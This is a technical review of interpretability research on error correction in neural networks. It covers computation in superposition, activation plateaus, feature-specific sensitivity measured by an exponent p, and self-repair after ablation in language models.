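*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that must compute AND for every pair of m features, each either present (1) or absent (0). For example, it might compute whether a text is in French and mentions a dog. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs. The obvious method gives each pair its own neuron, which computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The result is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise.

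Their method shares neurons between pairs:

1. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features and outputs the number present in its subset minus 1, or 0 if that is negative.
2. To find the AND of two features, average the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both.

Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, each with a 10% chance of reading any given feature. About 100 neurons then read both "French" and "dog". Suppose also that the text has three features. If French and dog are two of them, each of these 100 neurons outputs at least 1, and their average output is about 1.1. If the text is in French but has no dog, the average is about 0.2, because some of these neurons also read the other two features. If neither French nor dog is present, the average is about 0.03. So 10,000 neurons can distinguish all 499,500 pairs of features well, as long as few features are present at once.

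Sharing neurons causes the errors of 0.1 and 0.2, which pass into the next layer. Hänni and colleagues point out that the error may grow exponentially if such layers directly follow one another, so they put a correction layer after each computing layer. The correction layer takes in features whose interference is already fairly small and outputs the same features with much less interference. Its neurons also work in superposition, since d of them can correct about d^1.5 features, ignoring logarithmic factors, which would be about 32,000 features for d = 1,000.

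With these layers, a network can carry out a logical calculation with many steps. To work with m features at each step, its width must grow roughly as m^(2/3). It also needs twice as many layers as the calculation has steps, because half of the layers only remove noise. The result applies only to features that are either present or absent, and only if few are present at any step. Even then, the network fails on a negligible fraction of inputs. The result shows that correction makes deep computation in superposition possible, but not that training produces it.

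Hänni and colleagues' definitions also explain why a linear probe can sometimes read a feature that the next layer can't use. A probe can separate present from absent even if its readings are 0.51 and 0.49, which may be too close together for further computation. Their stricter definition requires that on every input the reading be within a small fixed amount of 1 if the feature is present and of 0 if it is absent. They proved that if two features are merely separable, there may be no MLP layer that makes their AND separable.

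Some features can be readable even though no part of the network uses them. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of input features readable. A probe can read out one pair by adding the outputs of the neurons where the two features have weights with the same sign and subtracting the outputs of those where the signs differ. If both features are present, their contributions reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second, so after the ReLU the first group has larger outputs on average. If only one or neither is present, the two groups' average outputs are about equal. A probe for "French text about a dog" might therefore succeed on an untrained layer if the layer receives clean signals for French and for dogs. This helps explain why probes score well on random networks, and it means a network could contain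 millions of readable combinations that don't affect its behaviour.

### Would training favour correction?

Murfet's *Simple versus Short* gives a theoretical reason why learning might favour networks that correct errors. The argument concerns Bayesian learning, which assigns probabilities to all possible parameter settings and updates them as data arrives. A solution becomes more probable when it fits the data well, and also when many nearby settings fit nearly as well. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, measures this second advantage with the learning coefficient, which is lower when there are more such settings. People often take this advantage to favour short programs, and Murfet's example shows that it also favours programs that recover from errors while they run.

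In the example, a simple computer runs a program but sometimes misreads one of its symbols. The probability of misreading, ε, is a parameter that learning can adjust. Suppose a single misreading spoils the output of one program, so its output is wrong with probability ε. Another program does the calculation three times and takes a majority vote, so its output is wrong with probability about 3ε². If fitting the data requires at most one wrong output in 10,000, the first program needs ε to be below 0.0001, but the second only needs it to be below about 0.0058, a range 58 times as wide. If the limit is one in a million, the range is almost 600 times as wide. Bayesian learning therefore favors the correcting program over an equally long program that fits equally well without correction, even though the correcting program takes longer to run.

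Murfet cautions that nobody knows whether neural network training has the same bias as Bayesian learning, since the relation between the two is not well understood. He suggests one possible example of error correction in transformers, where some attention parts take over when another fails.

Interference also differs from the errors in this argument, because it disturbs activations, while a misread program symbol corresponds to a changed weight. The same mechanism might handle both, because a slightly changed weight produces slightly changed activations, which later layers could clean up. But a network could also tolerate changed weights by computing the same thing in several places, without removing any noise from its features. A comment on Murfet's essay explicitly connects the argument to superposition, suggesting that training selects many short programs that run in superposition and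 constantly repair their data.

### When interference helps

The calculation with random directions treats interference as pure noise, but real features often occur together, so the interference between them may not be pure noise. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and then reconstruct lists of which words occur in passages of Wikipedia text. The lists covered 10,000 words, and the compressed vectors had far fewer dimensions, for example 1,000.

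In these networks, the directions for related words overlapped in useful ways. For example, "December" contributed to the reading for "Christmas", and the two words tend to occur together. The directions for the months formed a circle, like the circles researchers have found in language models.

An example with one dimension shows how this works. Let two features both have the direction 1/√2, so that the reading for each is

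½f₁ + ½f₂

If both features are present, both readings are exactly 1, and half of each is interference. Removing the interference would make the readings worse. The code can also reduce noise. If the true values are both 1 but noise lowers the second to 0.8, both readings are 0.9, which halves the total squared error. But the same code gives two readings of 0.5 when the first feature is present without the second, as in a passage about December that doesn't mention Christmas. It would then partly replace what is true of the passage with what is usually true.

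Prieto and colleagues found more of this helpful interference when the networks had to compress strongly, or when training penalised large weights, as it does for many language models. In an experiment with 12 features, networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle and used the correlations between them. Networks with six to ten dimensions placed features in opposite pairs and used a ReLU to remove the negative readings. A network can use both methods together, since some interference remains harmful when correlations are imperfect. Helpful interference weakens the case for correction, because it leaves a network with less noise to remove than the table indicates. But the network can't safely discard every weak signal, because some are evidence about related features.

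*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) challenges a more basic assumption, that features add. Hewitt trained two steering vectors that each pushed a language model towards a different task. Adding both steered it towards a third, unrelated task. A single vector could also steer the model towards four different tasks, depending on its strength. If a model's own features combine like this, √(k/d) describes the noise in a linear probe's output but not the effect of that noise on later layers. However, Hewitt searched for vectors with these effects, so the experiment doesn't show that they are common among the features the model normally uses. Noise correction would also produce some nonlinear response, because it would remove small changes but not larger ones.

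### If neurons are mostly clean

Researchers originally proposed superposition partly because so many neurons respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, responded to both cats and cars. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers misread such cases. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks this neuron detected a V shape that cats and cars share.

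Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units and estimates that about 90% of these units in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many units that appear to mix concepts seem to have a single concept that grew during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". In smaller versions of the image network, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of many kinds of car. They did not take on unrelated jobs to save space.

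Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

Other work supports parts of the claim. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as SAE entries do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in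 a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the name "John" in both cases.

If neurons mostly have one job, some steps of the argument for correction are weaker. Hänni and colleagues' method for computing ANDs deliberately gives each neuron many unrelated jobs, and the resulting errors are a main reason for correction layers. A network in which each neuron had only one job would not have errors of this kind.

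*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that the claim that a network uses superposition is separate from the claim that its neurons have several jobs. An MLP has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so the neurons' output directions would have to overlap even if each neuron had exactly one job. The interference calculation therefore still applies in the residual stream, and its result depends on how many neurons matter at once.

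In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its MLP parts, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those experts raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. This may be because many weak activations are interference that later layers ignore, though they might also carry information of little value. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

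inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 models with the same permitted rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose about twentyfold. Larger models also have more layers and dimensions, so this does not show whether interference in each layer gets worse. It does show that a small percentage of a large model can still be a great many neurons.

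A network could also limit the damage from interference by overlapping features that are rarely active together. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes how overlaps in the stream create connections between unrelated features. An earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found many such connections that had no effect across millions of tokens, because the two features were never active together. For example, a strong overlap between the features for a medieval legal term and a programming error does little harm if no text involves both.

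In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) accepts that the residual stream contains something like superposition but does not expect it in the neurons, because the stream has a greater need for compression and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Linsefors thinks correcting that interference would probably take more resources than it is worth. Hänni and colleagues' construction gives an idea of the resources needed, since it devotes half of its layers to correction. If Linsefors is right, a trained network mostly avoids the interference and removes the rest through the ordinary thresholds of its neurons.

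## Measuring noise correction in language models

Theory suggests that a network that computes in superposition has to remove interference between layers. To look for this in language models, researchers add noise of a known size to an activation at an early layer, run the remaining layers, and measure how far the activation at a late layer moves from its value in the run without noise. If the layers in between remove small amounts of noise, the late activation should hardly change until the noise reaches some limit, and then change a lot. The region around a real activation in which small changes make little difference is called an activation plateau.

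Researchers usually rotate the activation, because this changes its direction but not its length. If u is a direction of length 1 at right angles to the activation a, rotating a towards u by an angle α gives

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · u

where ‖a‖ is the length of a. For example, if a is [3, 4] and u is [−0.8, 0.6], the length is 5, and a rotation of 30° gives [0.60, 4.96].

In a space with many dimensions, rotating an activation by 40° in a random direction has little effect on any one feature, even though it moves the activation by 68% of its own length. Suppose the activation is a sum of k features with the value 1 in d dimensions, so that its length is about √k. The rotation lowers the reading of each active feature from 1 to cos 40° = 0.77 and adds random noise to every reading, with a standard deviation of about sin 40° × √(k/d) = 0.64√(k/d). This noise is smaller than the interference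 of √(k/d) that superposition already causes, so a network that tolerates its own interference should also tolerate most random rotations of this size.

### Plateaus and sensitive directions in GPT-2

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested GPT-2 small for noise correction, using ten-token pieces of web text. They rotated the activation at the last position, just before the second of the model's 12 layers. They then measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, using KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. For real activations, the KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°.

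A flat start alone proves little, because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change and so starts flat for any smooth network. Stronger evidence comes from comparing real activations with artificial ones, which Heimersheim and Mendel drew from a normal distribution. The same disturbances had a larger effect when applied to the artificial activations, and there was no plateau. When Heimersheim disturbed the 12th layer instead of the second, the difference between real and artificial activations disappeared. This suggests that the layers in between produce the plateau, not the final step that turns activations into probabilities.

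They also tested whether the output is more sensitive to disturbances in some directions than in others. Two real activations should differ in a limited number of features, some higher and others lower. A disturbance towards another real activation should therefore reach the limit for some feature sooner than a random disturbance, which spreads over all of them. The output did change sooner when they moved an activation towards another real one than towards an artificial one.

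Heimersheim soon came to doubt this second result. The direction from an activation a to another activation b is b − a, so moving along it also subtracts part of the original activation. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) compared such directions with differences between two unrelated activations, c − b, on about 2 million tokens. Directions that included −a changed the output more on average. Without −a, directions built from real activations had almost the same effect as directions built from artificial activations with the same averages and correlations. Heimersheim then added a note to the earlier report saying that this problem might largely explain the second result. The problem did not affect the first result, which came from applying the same disturbances to real and artificial activations.

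The better baseline also removed much of an unexplained gap found in earlier work, where replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction changed the output far more than a random disturbance of the same size did. Lee and Heimersheim found that the reconstruction's effect was generally closer to that of a c − b disturbance, although this varied between layers. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a random direction that ignores this is a weak baseline.

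### Stable regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved in a straight line from the activation A of one prompt to the activation B of another:

A + t(B − A), with t going from 0 to 1

Janiak and colleagues gradually changed the activation after the first layer from its value for prompt A to its value for prompt B, and measured how far the last layer's activation moved from its value for A. They tested a Qwen2 model with half a billion weights. For the prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the last layer's activation stayed close to its value for A, jumped near the middle, and then stayed close to its value for B. For two prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues concluded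 that the activations for "very" and "in" lie in different stable regions, each with its own kind of continuation, while those for "mist" and "dust" probably share one.

They repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from books, in models with up to 7 billion weights. The jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. In models with random weights the change was close to steady, so models learn whatever produces the plateaus. This control matters because probes and sparse autoencoders often score well on random networks too.

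The regions also seem to be large. Moving between two unrelated prompts usually crossed only one boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer switched between positive and negative. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

If a real activation is simply a sum of features, an activation assembled from features in the right proportions should have a plateau too. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested this with SAE directions in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They made artificial activations by replacing each active SAE entry in a real activation with another that is active about equally often. In a second version, they also matched the angles between the strongest entry and the others. They then moved real activations towards the artificial ones and recorded how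 far each could go before the last layer changed by a fixed amount.

Across 1,000 runs of each kind, real activations had the flattest plateaus. The angle-matched version was no better than artificial activations made without an SAE, and the simpler version was worse. Errors in the SAE's reconstructions explained little of the gap. SAE entries may not be the features the network uses. Alternatively, only certain combinations of features may be valid, which would make the network more like the repetition code, where validity depends on the whole string.

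Giglemiani and colleagues also noticed that the late layer's distance from its original state rose in a straight line before the jump, with a slope that differed from case to case. Later layers therefore seem to mostly amplify small disturbances much less than large ones, rather than erase them completely. This still improves the signal relative to the noise.

### The part of the network that makes plateaus

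In 2025 Matthew Shinkle and Stefan Heimersheim looked for the components responsible, using GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They moved between the activations of two texts that differed only in the last token and recorded the result at every later layer. The plateaus formed gradually, as each layer flattened them a little more and sharpened the boundary between them. The number of layers between the disturbance and the measurement mattered most, although early layers had a somewhat stronger effect than late ones.

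To separate the effects of attention and the MLPs, they froze each in turn by replacing its output at every layer with the average over all steps of the movement, so that it could no longer respond to the disturbance. Freezing attention hardly changed the plateaus, but freezing the MLPs removed them. Plateaus also occurred in a version of the model without layer normalisation, an operation that rescales activations before each part processes them. They then measured how strongly each MLP's output responds to a small change in its input. This sensitivity was low on the plateaus and peaked at the boundary.

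This fits the theory, in which neurons with thresholds clean up the features. The result could have been different, since attention also contains a function that can produce plateaus. It shows where the plateaus come from, but much of a transformer's nonlinear computation happens in its MLPs, so many other explanations of a sudden jump would involve them too. The result therefore doesn't establish what the plateaus are for.

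Layers also partly cancel each other's output without added noise. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. They call this correction too, although the part reversed may not have been a mistake.

### Testing whether features are special

A plateau shows that a network tolerates disturbances, but not that this tolerance is related to concepts. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested the more specific prediction that a network should be more sensitive to a disturbance along one feature's direction than to an equally large one that mixes two features' directions.

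The correcting function described earlier, which turns readings up to 0.25 into 0 and readings of 0.75 or more into 1, shows why. A disturbance of size 0.6 along one feature gives a reading of 0.6, which the function turns into 0.7. If the same disturbance is split evenly between two features at right angles, each reading is 0.42, which becomes 0.35, and the combined size is 0.49. The function lets more of a concentrated signal through than a spread-out one, because a spread-out signal looks more like interference.

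Their main experiments used Gemma 2 9B, a Google model:

1. Run the model on a five-token piece of web text and take the residual stream at the last position of layer 2.
2. Choose two candidate directions and adjust them slightly so that they are at right angles to each other and to the activation.
3. Rotate the activation by a growing angle towards one direction, towards the other, and towards various mixtures of them.
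4. For each angle, measure the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed runs at the second-to-last layer, and take the median over 30 texts.
5. Record the angle at which this distance first exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold separately for each pair, at half of the largest distance that both directions can reach alone.

They call the result the plateau-breaking angle, but the definition doesn't require the curve to be flat beforehand. The test measures which directions have the most effect, not how flat the plateau is. This may be why it works on a Gemma model even though Janiak and colleagues noted Gemma as an exception.

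### The exponent p

To summarise many such angles in one number, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim modelled the response R to a disturbance v as

R(v) = F(Σ wᵢ |fᵢ · v|^p)

Here each f is a direction that the network might favour, w is its sensitivity, and F turns the sum into a distance. The exponent p determines how much the response depends on whether the disturbance is concentrated in one direction.

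Suppose the two pure directions reach the threshold at angles α₁ and α₂. Let φ be the mixing angle, which is 0° for the first direction alone, 45° for an even mixture and 90° for the second alone. If other directions contribute almost nothing, the angle α at which each mixture reaches the threshold satisfies

(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

This is the equation of a superellipse, which in the scaled coordinates is a circle when p is 2 and gets closer to a square as p grows. Dividing by sin α₁ and sin α₂ means that two directions get a high p only if they are more sensitive than their mixtures, not simply because they are sensitive.

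For two equally sensitive directions and an even mixture, both terms are the same, so each must be ½. Solving for α gives

sin α = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) · sin α₁

When p = 2, the factor is 1, so the mixture reaches the threshold at the same angle as the pure directions. The factor is about 1.05 for p = 2.3 and 1.14 for p = 3.2, and it approaches 1.41 as p grows. If each pure direction reaches the threshold at 40°, the even mixture reaches it at about 42° for p = 2.3 and 47° for p = 3.2.

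With p = 2, the sum can't favour more directions than the space has dimensions, because it is a quadratic function of v, which d perpendicular axes and a strength for each describe completely. In the earlier example of three features in a plane at angles of 120°, suppose the features have equal weights. For a disturbance of length 1 along one feature, the squares of the three readings add up to 1.5. A disturbance of the same length at right angles to that feature has readings of 0, 0.87 and −0.87, whose squares also add up to 1.5. The total is the same in every direction, so the network couldn't treat the three features differently from any other direction. If a network holds many more features than dimensions and favours all of them, p has to be above 2.

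### Results in six models

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared three kinds of candidate feature direction with three kinds of control:

| Kind of direction | How they made it | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Average difference between matched texts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| SAE | The most active entries of a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
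| MELBO | A search for directions that change a later layer as much as possible | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Random difference | Average difference between randomly paired texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| PCA | Directions in which real activations vary most | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The 33 contrastive directions covered 14 concepts such as gender, wealth and verb tense, as well as ten natural languages and nine programming languages. The comparison used only the 318 pairs of directions that barely overlapped, because making two similar directions perpendicular would have distorted them.

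The random-difference control is the most demanding. Its directions come from averaging differences between real activations, just like the contrastive ones, but the paired texts have no concept in common. Their mean p was close to 2, so following the way real activations vary isn't enough to give a direction a high exponent. The evidence is strongest for the contrastive directions. The interval for MELBO only just excludes 2 and overlaps with the intervals for all three controls.

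These effects are small. An even mixture needs a sine about 5% larger at p = 2.3, while the measured points typically lay within 2% of the fitted curve. A single pair of directions therefore wouldn't be very convincing, but the average over many pairs is. The interval for that average also accounts for the 318 pairs sharing the same 33 directions.

If p measures how well a direction matches a feature, p should fall when the direction turns away from that feature. To check this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated 40 pairs of contrastive directions step by step towards random ones. The median p fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0.

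They also repeated the contrastive test in five other models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families, with between 1.7 and 9 billion weights. In other variations, they disturbed layers 5, 10 and 20, used Chinese text or code, halved or doubled the threshold, and added the disturbance instead of rotating. The mean stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 throughout.

### A network with known features

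Nobody knows the true features of these models, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tried their method on a small network whose features they knew. They took the design from Vaintrob's *A tale of three theories* (2026), which studied networks that learn to remove noise from a list of features. Two of the features are 1 and all the others are 0. The network receives the list with a little random noise added to each feature and has to restore the original, although it has far fewer neurons than features. The tested version had 1,024 neurons and 4, 8 or 16 times as many features.

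For the true features, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it was highest for the network with the most features. In one example with 8,192 features, two pure directions reached the threshold at disturbances of about 4.1 and 4.3, an even mixture of the two at 4.70, and random directions at 5.93. Putting the first three numbers into the superellipse equation gives a p of about 3. When the researchers turned the directions away from the true features, p fell towards 2. At a cosine similarity of about 0.8, it was already between 2.3 and 2.6.

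They therefore think 2.3 is probably a lower bound for language models, since contrastive directions are unlikely to match the model's own features exactly. This is plausible, but the small network differs from a language model in ways that matter here. Its weights were random, and the researchers adjusted only a few overall settings instead of training it. Its neurons use tanh³, which flattens small signals by design. Its input also has a separate coordinate for each feature, so the directions the researchers disturbed were exactly at right angles, whereas feature directions in a residual stream overlap.

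Overlap matters because the superellipse equation assumes that all other features contribute almost nothing, but many tiny contributions could add up to a large total. Suppose there are 100,000 features with equal weights in 1,000 dimensions. With p = 2.3, the contributions to a random disturbance of length 1 add up to about 40. A disturbance along one feature adds that feature's own reading of 1, for a total of about 41, so the feature barely stands out. With p = 4, the totals would be about 0.3 and 1.3. If the response model is taken literally, an exponent of 2.3 is too low to make so many features stand out. Either far fewer features matter at the layer that the researchers disturbed, or the true exponent is higher. It could be higher because a large total from other features would pull the measured exponent towards 2.

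A high p is also not enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximise p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They think p above 2 is necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature. This makes the test more useful for ruling out proposed features than for discovering new ones.

### Other explanations

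A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's report argued that a model that works well would have plateaus even without superposition. Slightly different inputs usually have the same correct answer, so a model that answers correctly can't be very sensitive to small differences between activations. Training doesn't require this for artificial activations, which never occur. If the model also reads information along particular directions, it will be more sensitive to changes along those directions than along random ones.

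Heimersheim agreed that the plateaus didn't distinguish a network with superposition from one without it. But he replied that the commenter had explained why we should expect plateaus, not how the network produces them. Something in the layers still has to stop a small disturbance from growing. The later results on p make a simple version of the commenter's explanation less likely. If later layers only took weighted sums of an activation's entries, the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed runs would be the square root of a quadratic function, and p would be exactly 2. A higher p requires something nonlinear, such as a threshold for each feature. But a network could have thresholds because it has to make decisions, such as whether a text is in French, even if it doesn't need to remove any interference.

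Computation in superposition is hard to establish even in small networks. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) re-examined a toy network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, and attributed its success mainly to noise in its training targets. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) found that a network learns all 100 functions about equally well if training penalises large errors more heavily. Whether training produces computation in superposition therefore seems to depend on the objective.

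Another explanation is that real activations lie close to a curved surface, or manifold, with fewer dimensions than the whole space, and that later layers return disturbed activations to it. This would also be noise correction, but the valid states would be points on the surface instead of combinations of clean feature values. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that this explanation is broadly consistent with their results. The low p for random differences is evidence against a simple version of it, because those directions also come from real activations. But an average of many unrelated differences may point away from the surface even if each activation lies on it, whereas a change in a single concept may follow the surface more closely.

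They also mention broad basins of attraction, regions from which later layers pull activations towards similar states, as in a Hopfield network. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found evidence for such basins in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They first measured how much each layer lengthens an activation. Real activations usually grew moderately, while artificial ones with the same averages and correlations tended to shrink at many layers. At the best layer of each model, this measure alone distinguished real from artificial activations with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997. As artificial activations passed through more layers, their growth became more like that of real ones.

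Finlayson and colleagues also found that the layers typically stretch a zone between two real activations, which pushes the two sides apart. Artificial activations mostly shared a single region with no such zone between them. This is the best evidence so far that layers move invalid states towards valid ones, but it is indirect, because an activation could grow at a normal rate without having become normal in other ways. The evidence doesn't favour superposition over a curved surface, since both could produce separate basins.

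The explanations may also be true together. For example, thresholds on many separate features could create the basins. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need cases where their predictions differ, such as how p should change with the number of features active at once. Until then, the results on p are stronger evidence for some nonlinear preference for certain directions than for superposition as its cause.

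### Which kind of error correction this is

Trained models respond much less to small disturbances than to large ones, mostly because of their MLPs. This is noise correction in a loose sense, even if some of the disturbance remains. It is harder to say that a model corrects errors in a particular concept, because the researchers disturbed short pieces of arbitrary web text, most of which presumably had little to do with the concept. They therefore mainly tested whether a model ignores a faint false signal for gender or wealth, rather than whether it restores a true one. To test restoration, they could take a text about a woman, weaken the gender signal at an early layer, and check whether later layers return it to its original value.

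A p above 2 also means that the pure direction for a concept passes through the network more easily than a mixture, so the network is best at suppressing disturbances that don't resemble any one concept. If a disturbance resembles a single concept strongly enough, later layers will process it as if the concept were present, much as a repetition code fails when too many copies flip.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim included honesty among their 14 concepts. Even a high p for its direction would mean only that the model responds more to a clear signal for honesty than to a blurred one.

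## Recovery from removed parts and from steering

An activation plateau absorbs only small disturbances, but models often recover some of their normal behaviour after larger ones, such as when researchers delete a whole component or steer the model hard towards an irrelevant concept. Whether this is error correction depends on whether the model returns to the same internal state, reaches the same output by another route, or only produces text that suits the prompt.

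### Removing a layer or a head

Each component adds a vector to the residual stream, and the model's last step turns this vector into a contribution to the score of every possible next token. This contribution is the component's direct effect. Later components also use the vector, so one might expect removing it to do more damage than losing the direct effect alone.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that removing part of a language model usually lowers the predicted token's score by less than that part contributed. They gave 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a person plays, to a 7-billion-weight version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model. To remove one layer's attention output, they replaced it with the same layer's output on other prompts. In their examples, an attention part two or more layers later then contributed more to the predicted token. The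 late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the token that the model favours, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the lost score. When other parts of a network compensate for a removed part in this way, it is called self-repair. The developers had not used dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, so the model had not learned self-repair that way.

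An attention part consists of several heads, each of which moves its own information between tokens. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from models of several families while the models processed ordinary text. They defined

self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's own contribution, so the model did better without the head.

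Part of this repair is a side effect of normalisation. Before the last step, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the division leaves the other components' contributions slightly larger. Suppose the correct token's score is 10, the head contributes 0.5 to it, and removing the head makes the other contributions 2% larger. The new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

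They traced another part of the self-repair to neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output. Suppose a head adds x to a token's score and a later neuron reads the head's output and subtracts 0.7x. Together they add 0.3x. Removing the head also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x, and the other 0.7x counts as self-repair. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports similar behaviour in GPT-2 small, on the sentences where the model has to choose between Mary and John. After researchers removed the three heads that copy the right name to the output, two heads that normally suppress names accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

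### Backups or counterweights

The same three heads also have backups. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found that removing all three lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backups at their normal outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response does support the answer. Rescaling explains little of this response, because the backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance when the researchers held the normalisation fixed. The response was also specific to these three heads, since removing other sets of three that did similar damage did not bring out the same backups.

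Gong and colleagues describe such backups as dormant until the main heads fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They studied four models that judged statements true or false, in each of which one or two neurons carried just over half of the signal for the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, they set them to a range of strengths λ. At λ = 1 a neuron has its normal value, at −1 it has its value for a matching statement with the opposite answer, and at 0 it is halfway between. Within this range, the contribution of a later component to the right verdict was close to a straight line:

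E = own + γλ

Suppose own is 1 and γ is −1.5. The component contributes −0.5 in the normal run, working slightly against the right answer, and 1 at λ = 0. To a researcher who compared only these two runs, the component would appear to correct an error, but it follows the same rule in both. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight.

Of 81 later components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to the contributions at three strengths predicted those at strengths in between fairly well, whereas the contribution of a component that switched on only after a serious loss would have stayed flat and then risen. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in this experiment.

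The two accounts can be reconciled, because a head can support the right answer in the normal run and still have a negative slope. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten of the relevant heads in GPT-2 small, and seven fitted the line, all as counterweights. Gong and colleagues also found that the backups' response grew as they removed more of the main heads, as counterweights' would. "Dormant" is therefore probably too strong for these heads, though the evidence for straight lines comes from only two narrow tasks.

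This kind of opposition also occurs in networks with no parts removed. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's output, the amount that the next layer reversed changed roughly in proportion. The pattern was absent early in one OLMo model's training and appeared about a fifth of the way through, so the model learned it from ordinary text.

### Compensating and restoring

In these experiments, a token's score recovers only in part. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether later layers also replace the features that the missing layer would have supplied.

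A recovered score is weak evidence that the network stores a concept. A counterweight subtracts a fixed share of a signal, whatever the signal stands for, so no part of the network needs to store the lost value after the removal. Rescaling requires even less of the network. A backup head that outputs "Mary" does supply the right content, but it copies the name from the intact sentence, which shows that the model has a second route to the answer.

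If later layers restored a weakened signal, such as the one for gender in a text about a woman, to its original value, that would be much better evidence of an encoded concept. Researchers would still have to check that those layers had not just recomputed the gender from the text.

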